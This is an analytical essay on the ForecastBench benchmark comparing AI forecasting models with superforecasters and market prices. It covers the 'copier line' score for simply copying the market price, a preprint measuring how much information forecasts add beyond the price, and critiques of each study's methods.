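The age of the human forecasts matters less than Good Judgment suggests, at least on market questions, because the adjusted score compares each forecaster with the market at the time of the forecast. For the superforecasters, that is the market of July 2024. This is fair if markets have stayed about equally good, which nobody has shown.

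Good Judgment also complains that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A model with good access to climate data has an advantage on that question, but this is little evidence of its judgement on a war or a coup. Because the institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill, the complaint makes Cassi's first place less important, though it doesn't undermine the ranking itself.

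Superforecasters raised a further problem in a survey the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, but many doubted that this would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one saying that, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The best of several hundred entries will usually look better than it is, whereas the superforecasters entered only once.

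Metaculus has fresh human forecasts from 2025 and 2026, when it repeated its comparison of professionals with AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, where 0 would be a tie. The difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.935). The professionals' lead had shrunk from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, so Good Judgment's statement in July that they had led every quarter "by a large margin" no longer holds. Professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard. These results support the institute's general conclusion with people and programs forecasting in the same season, although Good Judgment points out that the contest has only short-term questions.

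### The price in the question

Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the best model on market questions in October 2025, mostly copied the market price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price unchanged. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

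Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by only copying prices. The price in the question is ten days old when forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the due-date price. On the August scale, submitting the price in the question would get an index of 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line, and submitting the due-date price would get 72.3. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 were at or below 70.9. The superforecasters were 4.7 points above that line, and Cassi was 5.7 points above it.

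Models forecast much better with the price. The institute runs its own test models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. The median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored higher still.

Dominus also tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction that limits false findings to about 5% of those reported, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The post describes this as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses the adjusted score, which compares entries with the price on the due date. An entry that copied the price it was shown would score about 0.008 worse than the due-date price on average, so it could be among the 442. That count is sound for entries that lost to the due-date price,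 but it probably overstates how many lost to the price they were shown.

The superforecasters and Cassi came closest to beating the market, with *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.004 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately, without the correction, because other people had named them beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute named because it was already leading on many of the same questions.

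The level of the copier line depends on which questions are in the pool. About half of the market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and the average entrant does worst against the market on those questions. *TimeSeek* (2026), a separate test of AI forecasters, also found that models were most competitive when the market was near 50%. The same models would look better against the market on a leaderboard with more questions priced near 50%.

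Dominus recommends printing the copier line on the leaderboard. This would take almost no work, since the scoring code already computes the market's score, and it would stop people from reading an index of 70 as evidence of forecasting ability.

### Information beyond the price

The copier line marks the score of someone who adds nothing, but a score above or below it doesn't measure how much information a forecaster has beyond the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, preprint, June 2026) tries to measure this directly.

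Subtracting the market's Brier score from each model's doesn't measure how much information the model adds beyond the market price. If the models answered the same questions, the subtraction leaves their ranking unchanged, as a skill score does. In the July 2024 round, the market scored 0.069 and beat all 130 model set-ups. GPT-4o came first among the models with 0.100, about 0.03 behind the market, and 14 of the top 15 set-ups had seen the price. A table of "edge over the market" would therefore have put the models that best copied the price at the top. If the models answered different questions, the two-way adjustment for difficulty absorbs the market's score, so subtracting it still doesn't change the ranking.

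The preprint instead measures how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the price. It fits one logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the log odds of the price, then a second that also includes the log odds of the model's forecast. The information that the forecast adds is the gain in average log likelihood from the first regression to the second, in nats per question.

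A forecaster can score better than the market without adding any information by this measure. Suppose the market prices in the running example were D's underconfident forecasts. A would beat the market by 0.04 on the Brier score but add zero nats, because A's log odds are always 2.59 times D's and the first regression can already turn the price into A's forecasts. A badly calibrated forecaster can also lose to the market and still add information.

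Adding even a useless forecast to a regression improves its fit a little, by an average of 1/(2*N*) nats for *N* questions. That is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for the 28 or so that a typical superforecaster answered. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount from every estimate:

| Forecasters | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 25 rounds, 2024 to 2026 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
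| Superforecasters, July 2024 round | 0.109 | 0.091 |

For comparison, D loses 0.116 nats per question to underconfidence in the running example. The models' contribution did not grow from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series and, if anything, fell slightly, by 0.004 nats a year.

The result for models is based on nearly 371,000 forecasts and held in a check that fitted the regressions on half the questions and tested them on the other half. It covers the institute's own test runs, mostly of plain models, rather than systems like Cassi. Systems from outside teams, which often search the web, added 0.004 nats on average, but nearly all of that disappears without the best round. The method also can't rank individual models. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

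The evidence for superforecasters is much more limited, coming from 23 people and 56 questions in one round. In the preprint's comparison of people and models on those same 56 questions, the superforecasters led by 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.177. The true ratio could easily be far smaller than the 75 to 1 that the preprint reports.

The preprint also seems to have scored the market on the older price that entrants saw. It reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on the 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round. If the preprint did use the older price, the superforecasters had up to ten more days of news than the market they were compared with, and some of their 0.09 nats may come from that news. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) guards against the reverse problem by using the market price at each model's training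 cutoff, because a later price would reflect events the model couldn't know about.

Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems. Its suggestion that information comes from research rather than from larger models would help anyone selling such systems, but the preprint offers it only as a hypothesis. The main calculations use public data, and the scripts are available, so others can check them.

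*AIA Forecaster* gives some evidence on the other side. It describes a search-based system that had a Brier score of 0.075 on ForecastBench market questions, against 0.097 for the market. The best blend of the two gave the system a weight of 0.87 (interval 0.42 to 1). On a set of heavily traded markets, the market did better than the system, but a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight beat both. The system's developers wrote the report, so they too have an interest in the result. The heavily traded markets show why comparing scores alone is not enough, because a customer who ignored the system for losing to the market would have missed the blend's better forecasts.
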